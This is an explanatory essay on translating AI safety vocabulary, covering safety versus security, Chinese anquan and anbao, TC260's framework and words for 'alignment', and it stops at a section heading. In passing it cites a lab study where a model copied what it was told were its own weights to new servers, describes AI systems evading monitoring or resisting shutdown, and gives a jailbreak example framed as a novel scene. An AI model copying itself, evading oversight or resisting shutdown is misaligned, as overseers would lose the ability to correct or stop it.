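# Translating AI safety terms across languages and national security cultures

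## What the English terms mean and how a term is translated

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Most of its vocabulary comes from English, including "alignment", "jailbreak", "loss of control", and "safety" in the field's own sense. When a government that works in another language writes an AI law, negotiates an agreement or surveys its citizens about AI, someone has to find words for these ideas in that language. That person may be a translator, a diplomat, a pollster or an official setting up a testing institute. The first difficulty is that English speakers themselves do not agree on what the words mean.

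### Safety and security

Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm that a system causes, whether or not anyone intends it. Security means protection of systems, people or states against deliberate attack or misuse. A medical AI has a safety problem if biases in its design harm patients, even if its data is perfectly protected against theft. A self-driving car that drives well still has a security problem if a flaw lets a hacker take it over.

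Both cases come from *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), which also gives a neater example from network engineering. Alice sends Bob a message, and noise on the line may garble it. So she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. This catches accidental errors, but it doesn't catch Eve, who deliberately alters the message and replaces the checksum with one that matches. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and Eve both change the message, but protecting it from an opponent who thinks requires different tools.

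Lin and colleagues propose separating the terms by intent, with accidents under safety and attacks under security, but much of the field ignores this distinction. The nearest thing to a common reference text is the report that governments called for at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, which has an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and keeps "security" for resilience against technical interference such as cyberattacks. If a fraudster uses a properly working chatbot to write scam letters, that is a safety matter under the report's definition, but a security matter for Lin and colleagues because the misuse is deliberate.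 A translator does better to start from the wide sense of "safety", since official readers are likely to know it from the report, and to check whether each author uses the narrow one.

A translator who renders a speaker's definition of AI safety faithfully can still misreport what the speaker is talking about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that most researchers would accept that AI safety covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but that many of them talk and act as if it meant catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

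"AI security" is looser still. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, describes how the phrase has changed meaning within a decade. It used to refer mainly to the study of doctored inputs that fool a narrow system, such as an image classifier. Since large language models arrived, it has also covered the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), AI-assisted hacking and the containment of AI agents that might act maliciously. Some people now use it for the place of AI in national security strategy. A minister who promises to "strengthen AI security" may therefore mean protecting servers better or competing with a rival power. "Control" also has a range of meanings, from steering AI systems in general to one particular set of guardrails for very advanced ones.

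Gekker and colleagues advise separating disputes that a clearer definition would end from those in which people hold different assumptions or goals. Translators can apply this advice directly. They can clear up a misunderstanding by asking the author, but the translation has to preserve a real disagreement, which a well-meant standard term can hide.

### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

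Only one party's wishes matter in that experiment, but several parties' wishes matter outside the laboratory. The glossary of the 2026 report lists developers, users, specific communities and society as a whole, "depending on the context". Their wishes can conflict. For example, a recommender system that maximises clicks does what the company wants but may leave the public more addicted or more polarised.

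Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, reduce the confusion over "AI alignment" to two questions: what are we aligning, and with what? They find three main answers in the research literature. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does the job its developers set. Under "social judiciousness", alignment depends on whether the system, in its actual setting, creates or worsens harmful trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", the concern is that a very capable future system might pursue its own ends against human interests. Researchers with this last concern were the first to use the phrase "AI alignment", around 2016, and others adopted it later.

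The meanings can also conflict. Work that makes a chatbot state fewer falsehoods looks like progress to someone worried about misinformation, but it may look like a more competent system without matching precautions to someone worried about AI takeover. Jha and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which refers to "alignment with human intent" but does not distinguish between the meanings where it discusses audits. An auditor could therefore test for demographic bias when the concern was a system that copies itself, or the reverse.

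Their argument is conceptual, and they do not count how often each meaning occurs, but other writers report the same looseness. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) describes "alignment" as a catch-all for contested aims that range from user engagement to social acceptability. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further and argues that human intentions and values do not determine a single target. In English, a writer can say "aligned AI" without saying with whom. A translator whose language requires that information has to ask the author, and some authors will not have decided.

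### Jailbreak and loss of control

Jailbreaking a model means getting it to produce something its safeguards should make it refuse. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a weapon might give the instructions when the user asks for them as a scene in a novel. The glossary of the 2026 report defines the term slightly more narrowly, mentioning only harmful content, but English speakers largely agree on what it means. The prison metaphor makes it hard to translate.

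Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a jailbreak, by contrast, a person gets round the safeguards, but the people who run the system can still switch it off. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. The researchers stayed in charge throughout, so this was not loss of control. It would have been if the model had done the same on the open internet and nobody could find and shut down the copies.

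The wording of the standard definition of loss of control has changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition, described systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the main text of the 2026 edition, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", but the glossary still has the 2025 wording. Two negotiators can therefore quote different definitions from the same document.

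The glossary's "no clear path" describes what people know at the time, while the main text's "extremely costly" describes what it would take to recover. Suppose a government knew it could stop a runaway system by shutting down most of the country's data centres, but doing so would be ruinous. That case meets the main text's definition and arguably fails the glossary's. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the newer wording because that wording confines the term to catastrophic cases, and it bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A translator should cite the main text and keep those two conditions distinct.

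Loss of control also has an active and a passive form. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and come to rely on them. One clinical study found that after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without the AI. This is not itself loss of control, but it is the sort of dependence from which the passive form would grow. The 2026 edition examines only the active form in its chapter on loss of control and mentions the passive form in a footnote and the glossary. A translation built on a verb like "escape" or "seize" would leave out the passive form.

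Other English definitions of loss of control use different thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and doesn't specify how hard recovery must be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a lower threshold, that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, but then studies only systems that seek power. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) has the lowest threshold of these, accepting that a chatbot that circumvents a single guardrail is technically a loss of control event. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, clear definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and found none. Chinese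 and American definitions add another difference.

### Four ways to carry a term over

Spanish has a word, *sobremesa*, for the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. English has no equivalent, and *Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to show a translator's options. "They enjoyed a long sobremesa" keeps the Spanish word as a loanword. "A long over-table" is a calque, a literal translation of the parts. "A long after-dinner chat" approximates the meaning with a familiar English phrase. The translator can also explain the custom in the sentence or in a note. Someone translating "alignment" from English has to choose among the same options.

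A **loanword** copies the foreign term's sound or spelling. It has no native associations at first, and specialists can easily trace it back to the English literature. *Contribution au Niveau de l'Approche Indirecte à Base de Transfert* (2019), a French work on machine translation, calls borrowing the simplest procedure and notes that translators use it particularly where the target language has no equivalent. When a loanword fails, it is usually because outsiders can't infer anything about its meaning from the word itself.

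Languages differ in how often they translate technical AI terms rather than borrow them from English. In *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*, Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024) collected about 5,000 such terms and used a language model to classify whether each language usually translates or borrows them. The share translated was 95% for Chinese, 80.5% for Russian, 73% for Arabic, 72% for French and 53.8% for Japanese. These are the model's estimates, and they probably understate the use of English because a term counted as borrowed only if no part of it was in the local language. Still, a loanword that looks normal in a Japanese paper may look foreign in a Chinese one.

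A **calque** gives readers familiar parts and keeps a visible link to the original. French made *guerre froide* out of "Cold War", and German made "skyscraper" into *Wolkenkratzer*, a scraper of clouds. But readers can take the parts literally, as any English reader would with "over-table". According to the French work, calques lead very easily to wrong meanings or nonsense. A literal translation may take on the original's meaning as people keep using it, so a calque is more likely to work for a ministry, which can repeat it in every document for years, than for the translator of a single article.

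An **existing native word** is already familiar to readers, but it brings its existing meanings, which may be wider than the English term's. Chinese *anquan* (安全), for example, means both safety and security. The risk of a mismatch seems to grow with the distance between languages. When Bremerman and colleagues had bilingual readers rank translations into English, the method closest to using an existing word ranked fairly well for Spanish but last for Japanese.

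An **explanatory phrase**, such as "making an AI system do what its developers intend", is clear to someone who has never met the idea. But it is too long for the name of an institute, and officials who need it repeatedly will shorten it to something the translator did not choose. A less obvious problem is that the phrase is more specific than the English term. This example refers to developers, but the author may have meant society.

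Translators can combine these methods, and the little evidence there is favours doing so. In the same study, readers ranked seven English versions of each Spanish or Japanese sentence. On average, they ranked versions with an added explanation highest and those with bare loanwords lowest, often remarking that a sentence with a foreign word left in it felt incomplete or wrong. They liked explanations more when they imagined reading a textbook and less when they imagined watching a film. The study covered only everyday sentences translated into English, and engineers in Seoul or São Paulo, who meet English terms at work every day, may mind them much less. For a law or a handbook, though, it seems sensible to give a short term with its explanation at first use and the term alone after that.

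Translation software can't replace a translator's judgment about which term to use. Liu and colleagues gave their terms to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google Translate, and in most of the languages all three agreed on only about 15% of them. Those systems are old, and newer ones may agree more often, but agreement would not show that a term is right. Dictionaries of AI terms already exist in Arabic, Chinese, French and Russian, and a translator should check them before coining a term.

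### The threats behind the words

Threat perception is what a public or government believes endangers the country, and how seriously, whether or not that belief is accurate. It matters for translation because people fill a vague term with a danger they already know. If hackers shut down the local hospital last winter, a promise of "AI safety" will make many residents think of hackers. Specialists do something similar. Jha and colleagues trace part of the dispute over alignment to a split between researchers who fear incompetent systems and those who fear very competent ones.

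Security culture is a country's established habits of naming threats and assigning responsibility for them. Suppose a chatbot tells a user how to make a poison. One country might send the case to a product regulator, who asks the company for better tests, while another might send it to the interior ministry, which looks for a culprit. Officials in both countries may know equally little about AI, but they follow routines that predate it. The term used to describe the case helps determine which agency receives it.

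Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars who argued that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody succeeds in presenting it as a matter of survival, whether or not the state's survival really depends on it. Later scholars added that securitisation can also happen quietly, through surveillance and office routine. A securitised issue gets a lot of attention, and it may drop out of ordinary political debate. A translator can unintentionally contribute to securitisation by choosing the word that the army and the police use.

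### The order of work

A translator first needs to establish which sense the English text's author has in mind. The translator then chooses a word, using one of the four methods or a mixture, and checks which threat it brings to mind for its readers. If the term will appear in an agreement, the two sides next have to agree on a definition, or at least record where theirs differ. A survey can show whether the public understands the word as intended. After that, the term is ready to be used in the name and remit of a national institute, and in tests of how AI models behave in the local language. Mistakes become harder to correct at later stages, because a translator can correct a glossary in an afternoon but renaming an institute may require an act of parliament.

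## Translating "safety" and "security" where one word covers both

Translators often have to deal with "safety" or "security" first, because one of them tends to be in the title. Many languages use a single everyday word for both. In Spanish, "AI safety" and "AI security" can both become *seguridad de la IA*, so "we need AI safety as well as AI security", translated literally, becomes a request for the same thing twice. Other languages have two or more words, but these don't always correspond to the English pair.

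### Ten languages compared

The Chinese row below follows *此安全非彼安全*, or *Not All anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026). The other rows give common dictionary equivalents, which a translator should check with an engineer and a security official in the relevant country because usage varies between industries.

| Language | Safety | Security | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *anquan* (安全) | *anquan* (安全) | Zhao proposes *anbao* (安保) for security |
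| German | *Sicherheit* | *Sicherheit* | Engineers often borrow the English words |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | *seguridad* | Aviation has *seguridad operacional* for safety |
| Russian | *bezopasnost* (безопасность) | *bezopasnost* | *Zashchishchyonnost* (защищённость), "protectedness", can mark security |
| Ukrainian | *bezpeka* (безпека) | *bezpeka* | *Zakhyshchenist* (захищеність) works the same way |
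| French | *sécurité* or *sûreté* | *sûreté* or *sécurité* | The industry decides which is which |
| Arabic | *salama* (سلامة) or *aman* (أمان) | *amn* (أمن) | *Aman* and *amn* look alike and share a root |
| Hebrew | *betichut* (בטיחות) | *bitachon* (ביטחון) | Computer security is usually *avtacha* (אבטחה) |
| Japanese | *anzen* (安全) | *sekyuriti* (セキュリティ) | National security is *anzen hosho* (安全保障) |
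| Korean | *anjeon* (안전) | *boan* (보안) | National security is *anbo* (안보) |

French has two words, but their meanings depend on the industry. At a nuclear plant, *sûreté* means preventing accidents. In aviation, it means preventing hijackings and bombings, while *sécurité* means preventing accidents. A translator who always renders *sûreté* as "security" will therefore mistranslate it in texts about nuclear plants.

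Japanese and Korean have different words for the security of computers and the security of the nation, but English uses "security" for both. A Korean translator therefore has to find out whether "AI security" means *boan* (computer security) or *anbo* (national security).

People whose language has one word for both safety and security still understand the difference between an accident and an attack. Zhao makes this point about Chinese researchers, who know the difference but have to explain it each time because no settled pair of words expresses it. The explanation takes a few seconds in conversation, but there is no room for it in a title, a keyword or a box on a form.

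### A proposal to split the Chinese word

In May 2026, Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering proposed that Chinese computer scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. AI safety would remain 人工智能安全, and AI security would become 人工智能安保.

*Anbao* is already a Chinese word for protecting people and places. When China's embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies set up a body to coordinate protection, they put *anbao* in its name. The word also combines easily with others, as in 安保风险 (security risk) and 网络安保 (cybersecurity).

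Chinese has settled names for some branches of safety and security. "Functional safety", which deals with failures in electronic control systems, is 功能安全. Information security is 信息安全, and cybersecurity is 网络安全. But the only word for security in general, including guarded buildings, supply chains and stolen AI models, is *anquan*, which also means safety. This makes the names of some research topics almost unreadable. "Security-informed safety" means taking possible attacks into account when arguing that a system won't hurt anyone. Zhao points out that it becomes 安全知悉的安全, roughly "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

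Zhao considers other candidates for "security". 安防 (*anfang*) sounds natural, but it makes people think of burglar alarms, video surveillance and door locks, and is too narrow for cryptography or protecting model weights. 保密性 covers only confidentiality. 安全防护, "safety protection", explains the idea but is too long to build other terms from.

Laws, standards and institutions would keep their official names. An author citing China's Cybersecurity Law would still write 网络安全, and could add a note at first use that the article calls this field 网络安保. Zhao also asks authors to put the English word in brackets the first time they use either term, and to avoid *anquan* alone in a title, abstract or keyword if the paper is about attacks. Popular writing need not change. Those who adopt the new word should record it in bilingual glossaries, course outlines and dataset labels, so that others can find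 examples of it.

Zhao decides which word applies using a test from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical systems. Safety is about the system harming its environment, and security is about the environment harming the system. A software fault that makes a hospital pump deliver the wrong dose is a safety problem, while a thief copying patient records from the pump is a security problem. Zhao offers the test as a quick guide and not a complete definition, since one kind of problem can lead to the other. A cyberattack can make a train's brakes fail, and an emergency maintenance password that engineers added for safety can let an attacker in.

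Zhao's main example is a self-driving car. Its makers submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe, and claim to have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified. But an attacker could bypass the signature check on wireless software updates and install a version that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. The car might then fail to react to something it used to recognise, so a security problem would defeat the safety claim.

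If the review papers call both matters 安全问题, "*anquan* problems", the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete. They may not ask for a model of possible attackers, evidence that the signature check works or controls on software suppliers. The example is hypothetical, and Zhao doesn't report a real review that went wrong this way, but reviewers could plausibly miss a necessary question for this reason. A review form with separate boxes for accidents and attacks would be a simple precaution in any language.

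### Three objections to the new word

The first objection, which Zhao calls the strongest, is that established usage can't be changed. *Anquan* appears in Chinese laws, standards, textbooks, and the names of academic disciplines and professional qualifications. Zhao replies that the change can start in new papers and courses, where nobody has to rename anything. The old usage also makes reform more urgent, because an ambiguous term in checklists and database fields affects what people record and can later find. Whether *anbao* spreads or is dropped will depend on how useful it proves.

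This reply shows that a change would be useful and easy to try, but not that it is likely, and Zhao doesn't resolve a problem with the transition. *Anbao* is clear from the first day because few people would use it for accidents, but *anquan* remains ambiguous. In a paper that follows Zhao, 人工智能安全 leaves out hacking, while in a government document it may include it. Readers can't tell which meaning is intended unless the author explains. While both conventions exist, the bracketed English may help readers more than the new word.

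The second objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao replies that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" didn't either, and that a word from public life usefully reminds people that security involves organisations and social order as well as algorithms. The first reply is convincing, since people get used to odd words. The second is weaker, because Zhao rejects *anfang* for calling up physical protection, but the example from Peru is physical protection too. A word that makes people think of guards may also make AI security sound like a job for the police. Zhao would need to show that *anbao* has this problem less than *anfang* does, which a small survey of engineers could test.

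The third objection is that safety and security are so intertwined that separating them is pointless. Zhao answers that causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine, yet doctors still need a separate word for each. This is the strongest reply. The car example makes sense only to someone who can say that a security failure defeated a safety claim.

But the reply doesn't settle where the boundary lies, and deliberate misuse is the hard case. A chatbot that writes scam letters for a fraudster harms people around it, so by Zhao's test this is a safety problem, but Zhao's glossary lists resistance to misuse under AI security. English definitions also differ on such cases, so a translator should write "misuse", for which most languages have a good phrase.

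### One Chinese framework in English

Translating from Chinese into English raises the opposite problem. The translator has to choose between "safety" and "security" each time *anquan* appears, even if the author never chose between the two meanings.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is a good example. TC260 is the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the framework is a non-binding guide to AI risks and how to address them. A second version followed in September 2025. Both versions came with an official English translation (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*), which is the source of the English wording below.

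TC260's 2024 framework is titled 人工智能安全治理框架 in Chinese, and TC260 translates *anquan* (安全) as "safety" in the English title. In the body of the text, its translation of the word varies from passage to passage.

| Passage in the 2024 version | Official English | What the passage concerns |
|---|---|---|
| First principle | "sustainable security" | A general principle of Chinese policy |
| Aims | "AI safety risks" | Harm from AI in general |
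| Overview of risks | "Safety and security risks" | The same range of harm |
| Supply chains | "supply chain security" | Disrupted supplies of chips and software, for example through export restrictions |
| AI-generated content | "information and content safety" | False, discriminatory or illegal output |
| Same paragraph | "ideological security" | Political ideas |
| AI in everyday life | "economic and social security risks" | Errors and attacks affecting, for example, self-driving cars |
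| Emergency response | "AI safety hazards, AI security threats" | Incidents that need quick action |

The usual Chinese term for each of these phrases contains *anquan*. Most of the English choices are reasonable individually, since "national security" and "data security" are fixed phrases and "national safety" would sound strange, but they cause problems when read together.

Readers of only the English text are likely to miss the link between the title and the first principle, which calls for "equal emphasis on development and security". In English, this looks like a remark about national policy in a document about AI safety. The wording comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which TC260 wrote the framework to implement. The initiative's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the phrase 发展和安全并重, which contains the same word, *anquan* (安全), as the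 framework's title. A Chinese reader sees one idea that applies to everything from general national policy to the testing of a chatbot.

TC260 also doesn't sort risks into accidents and attacks, although English readers may infer that division from the phrase "safety and security risks". Its list of "AI's inherent safety risks" includes unexplainable and biased models, but also stolen model parameters, hidden backdoors and foreign restrictions on chip exports. All of these fit under *anquan*, though an English-speaking engineer would probably call the theft a security problem and the export restrictions a trade dispute.

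"Social security" is a misleading translation because to most English speakers it means pensions and benefits. TC260 is referring to failures that could hurt people or disturb the economy. *人工智能的社会安全风险及其治理路径* (Rong and Ren, 2023) has the same problem. Its English title is "The Social Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence", but the journal ran it in a section on disasters and public safety. "Risks to public safety and order" would be clearer in both cases.

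Someone who reads only the Chinese, in turn, misses what the English wording suggests to foreigners. "AI Safety" in the English title encourages them to connect the framework with AI safety institutes and the *International AI Safety Report*, and to expect the same concerns. The Chinese title is neutral and doesn't suggest this connection. In the passage on emergencies, the translators put "safety" with "hazards" and "security" with "threats". An English-speaking engineer will read that as a careful distinction between accidents and attackers, and may expect the Chinese side to keep to it.

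Version 2.0, published in 2025, also mixes "safety" and "security" in English. Sheehan and Singer quote its calls for "establishing an AI safety assessment system" and for better assessment of "security flaws propagation" from open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. They explain the second phrase as the spread of defects from a base model to the models built on it. In English, a "security flaw" is something an attacker can exploit. The usual Chinese phrase, 安全缺陷, could equally describe a defect that makes a model unreliable without an attacker. A developer who relied on the English could test only for flaws that attackers can exploit and overlook other defects. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the English comes at the back of the same document as the Chinese, so the original wording is easy to check.

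Other translators have made different choices for the same text. The law firm Haynes Boone titled its article on the 2024 document *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024). China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, also used "artificial intelligence security", and said the framework would help create a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" ecosystem, where the official English has "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent". A year later, China Daily used "safety" in the headline *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025). A reader could easily conclude that China had moved from security to safety, when only the English wording had changed.

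Research papers have the same problem. Two articles in one Chinese engineering journal share two authors and have *anquan* (安全) in their titles. The journal's English title for *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* (Li, Qi and Fang) refers to a "Safety Risk Assessment Framework", while its English title for *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refers to "Security Governance". Anyone who searches in English for work on AI safety in China will find the first but may miss the second. Searching for both English words, or for 安全, avoids this.

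### The case for leaving it vague

Some people would rather keep one broad word, partly because they think the two fields overlap too much to be managed separately. Lin and colleagues want to keep the terms apart, but they supply good evidence for the overlap. A security breach can cause a safety failure, as when an attacker hijacks a car and makes it crash. A safety flaw can also create a security risk, as when propagandists take advantage of a model's predictable bias. Fixing one weakness may create another, and publishing how a model works helps safety researchers find faults but can also show attackers what to exploit.

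The overlap between safety and security is a good reason for staff in the two fields to work together, but they still need separate words to say concisely who should do what. An organisation can have a single department for both and still keep separate lists of safety tests and security tests.

The other argument for ambiguity, that it helps people agree, is harder to dismiss. A broad word lets each party support a text for its own reasons. The framework may be an example of this within one country. The internet regulator guided the project, and research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, from politically sensitive content to the loss of human control over AI. *Anquan* covers all of them. Having to choose between "safety" and "security" for the title might have started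 an argument about whose document it was. That is a guess, as nobody has published an account of the drafting, but it fits how negotiators often work.

People who use the same word may wrongly assume that they have the same aim. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes, cites a warning from Sheehan about the Chinese Communist Party's call for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". According to Sheehan, this phrase has historically referred mainly to national security and to China's own control over the technology, and less to whether the systems work safely. A foreign official who hears only "safe" may leave a meeting believing that both sides want the same tests.

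Ambiguity can be harmless for years in a statement of principles, but work on technical standards can follow quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for the standards to implement the first framework only four months after releasing it. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. An engineer who has to meet a standard needs to know whether to look for faults, simulate an attack or do both. Drafters can therefore leave the word vague in the preamble, but they should define it before anyone writes a test.

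### Which solution to use when

A new word such as *anbao* suits a community that writes a lot, shares its publications and can correct its members' usage. A university department or a standards committee can agree to use it and teach it to newcomers. It doesn't suit a translator working alone on one report, whose readers will wonder what the unfamiliar word means and whether it implies something special. It also doesn't suit a translation of a law, which has to keep the official term so that readers can find the original.

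In a specialist text, the safest choice is to add the English word in brackets after the translated term. Writing "安全 (safety)" adds only a few characters, leaves official names unchanged and lets readers look up the literature. Translators working into English can write "safety (*anquan*)" at important points. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* uses "safety/security" in most of the source titles it translates, and comments in the main text where the ambiguity matters. The slash form works well in references but is tiring to read in ordinary prose. Brackets don't help people who don't know the English distinction, and they don't work in speech.

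Chinese institutions already handle much of the problem by adding a qualifier, an ordinary word that narrows the broad one. In January 2026, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, compared 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) with traditional 网络安全 (network *anquan*) and 数据安全 (data *anquan*). But such qualifiers don't specify whether the thing they name causes or suffers the harm, so "AI *anquan*" may mean protecting AI from people or protecting people from AI.

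"Technical *anquan*" excludes ideology and border defence, which can be useful in a negotiation between engineers, but it doesn't separate safety from security, because hacking is technical too. Where that distinction matters, the qualifier should name the source of the danger. For "the safety and security of advanced AI", a Spanish translator could write *la seguridad de la IA avanzada, tanto frente a fallos como frente a ataques*, which adds "against both failures and attacks". If the source text counts misuse as a safety problem, as the *International AI Safety Report* does, the translator should also add *usos indebidos* ("misuse"). Such phrases are long for a title but work well in a law, a survey question or a speech.

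Deliberate ambiguity is right when the original is deliberately ambiguous or when both sides have knowingly agreed to leave a point open. A single word that covers both safety and security preserves that ambiguity. In a language with two words, the translator may have to use both, as TC260's translators did with "safety and security". Recording the reason in the translation file makes it less likely that an editor will later replace the vague term with a precise one that nobody agreed to.

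## Choosing words for "alignment" and "jailbreak"

"Alignment" and "jailbreak" are both metaphors, the first from putting things in a straight line and the second from prison. They cause opposite problems in translation. "Alignment" doesn't tell readers whose wishes the AI system should follow, which they need to know, while "jailbreak" wrongly implies that there is a prisoner.

Official translations are the first place to look for existing words. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* has summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. In the Chinese summary, "safety and security" is 安全和安保, the same pair Zhao proposed more than a year later. The EU's AI Act is available in all 24 official EU languages, including French, German and Spanish, and every version has equal legal force. Neither source covers Japanese, Korean, Ukrainian or Hebrew, so translators into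 those languages depend more on national institutes and research papers.

### Words for "alignment"

The words below are in common use, but specialists in several of these languages haven't settled on standard terms. A translator should check a recent paper or official text before adopting any of them.

| Language | Word | Type | Other meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *duiqi* (对齐) | Calque | Straightening text or a row of people |
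| Japanese | *araimento* (アライメント) | Loanword | Adjusting a car's wheels |
| Korean | *jeongnyeol* (정렬) | Calque | Lining up; in computing, sorting data |
| Russian | *vyravnivanie* (выравнивание) | Calque | Levelling, evening out |
| Russian | *soglasovanie* (согласование) | Native word | Agreement; official sign-off |
| Ukrainian | *uzhodzhennia* (узгодження) | Native word | Agreement, coordination |
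| Spanish | *alineamiento*, *alineación* | Calque | *Alineación* is also a football line-up |
| French | *alignement* | Calque | A row of objects; falling into line with someone |
| German | *Alignment* | Loanword | None for most people |
| German | *Ausrichtung* | Native word | Direction; the staging of an event |
| Arabic | *muwa'ama* (مواءمة) | Native word | Harmonising, adapting |
| Arabic | *muhadhah* (محاذاة) | Calque | Positioning text on a page |
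| Hebrew | *yishur* (יישור) | Calque | Straightening, for example of teeth |

Many of these words translate the metaphor literally, and readers outside the field may take them literally. A Korean programmer knows *jeongnyeol* from sorting algorithms, so "AI *jeongnyeol*" can look like a term for sorting data. Hebrew *yishur* sounds much like *ishur*, which means approval, so people listening to a speech may confuse the two.

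In Spanish, *una IA no alineada* can be misread politically, because the *países no alineados* are the non-aligned countries, which stayed out of both Cold War blocs. A foreign minister who hears the phrase may take it to mean an AI system independent of the great powers, and approve of it. *Desalineada* ("out of line") avoids this misreading.

### Aligned with whom?

In all ten languages the noun can stand alone, as it can in English, but its ordinary meaning often suggests whose wishes count.

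Many Japanese readers will know *araimento* as the term for adjusting a car's wheels to the manufacturer's specification. Readers who think of this will probably assume that the developer sets the standard for an AI system. Those who don't know the word will have to look it up, which may be better than guessing wrong. German *Alignment* doesn't have this association, because German drivers use other words for wheel alignment.

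Russian *soglasovanie* means bringing things into agreement. Readers will wonder who the other party to the agreement is, and a writer can tell them by adding *s* ("with") and a noun, which is an advantage over a loanword. However, the word also suggests a negotiation in which both sides have a say, whereas developers who align a system change only the system. *Soglasovanie* is also the bureaucratic term for the round of signatures a document needs before a ministry can issue it, so an official who skims a heading about the *soglasovanie* of AI may expect a procedure for approving AI systems. The word therefore works better in running text, where a "with" phrase can follow, than in a title.

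Official English sometimes names, or seems to name, the party that AI should be aligned with. The AI Act, for example, refers to "alignment with human intent" (reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page). The same phrase had already appeared in the declaration that governments, including China's, endorsed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 (quoted in the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*).

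A chatbot that writes scam letters for a fraudster is following "human intent", but both texts mention intentional misuse separately, so the drafters evidently didn't mean that any human's intent would do. They didn't specify whose intent they did mean, and a translator shouldn't either, which rules out "the user's intent" and "the developer's intent". An adjective usually leaves this open, such as *humaine* in French, *humana* in Spanish or *chelovecheskii* in Russian. The Russian genitive *cheloveka*, "of a human being", may sound more natural, but it could refer to humanity or to one person using the system.

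Journalists often choose a meaning for "alignment" without noticing. The 52spain news article *Yoshua Bengio, ganador del Premio Turing* uses the standard Spanish phrase *problema de alineamiento de la IA*, but its headline is about AI disobeying human orders. Its readers will take alignment to mean obedience to whoever gives the order, which fits a chatbot that ignores instructions but not a recommender system that serves its owner at the public's expense.

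A translator may also have reason to name the party a system is aligned with when the English author hasn't, provided the author can confirm it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI developers treat "aligned" as if it meant "safe". To a safety engineer, a system that does what its makers or clients want has met a requirement, but the engineer still has to ask whom it might hurt.

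Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that is required to move into the correct lane for its next turn. From this Khlaaf derives a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reached its lane by cutting in would be aligned with its passenger's wishes but dangerous to other road users.

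Khlaaf argues that complex systems cause harm even when they meet well-intentioned specifications, so somebody has to assess the risks separately. This seems a sound answer to the objection that a properly aligned car wouldn't cut in because human values include not running other people off the road. It also gives translators a reason to avoid vague paraphrases that blur alignment and safety, such as "behaves properly" or "safe and reliable AI", and to use "acts as its developer intends", which keeps the two distinct.

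### *Duiqi* in research papers and state documents

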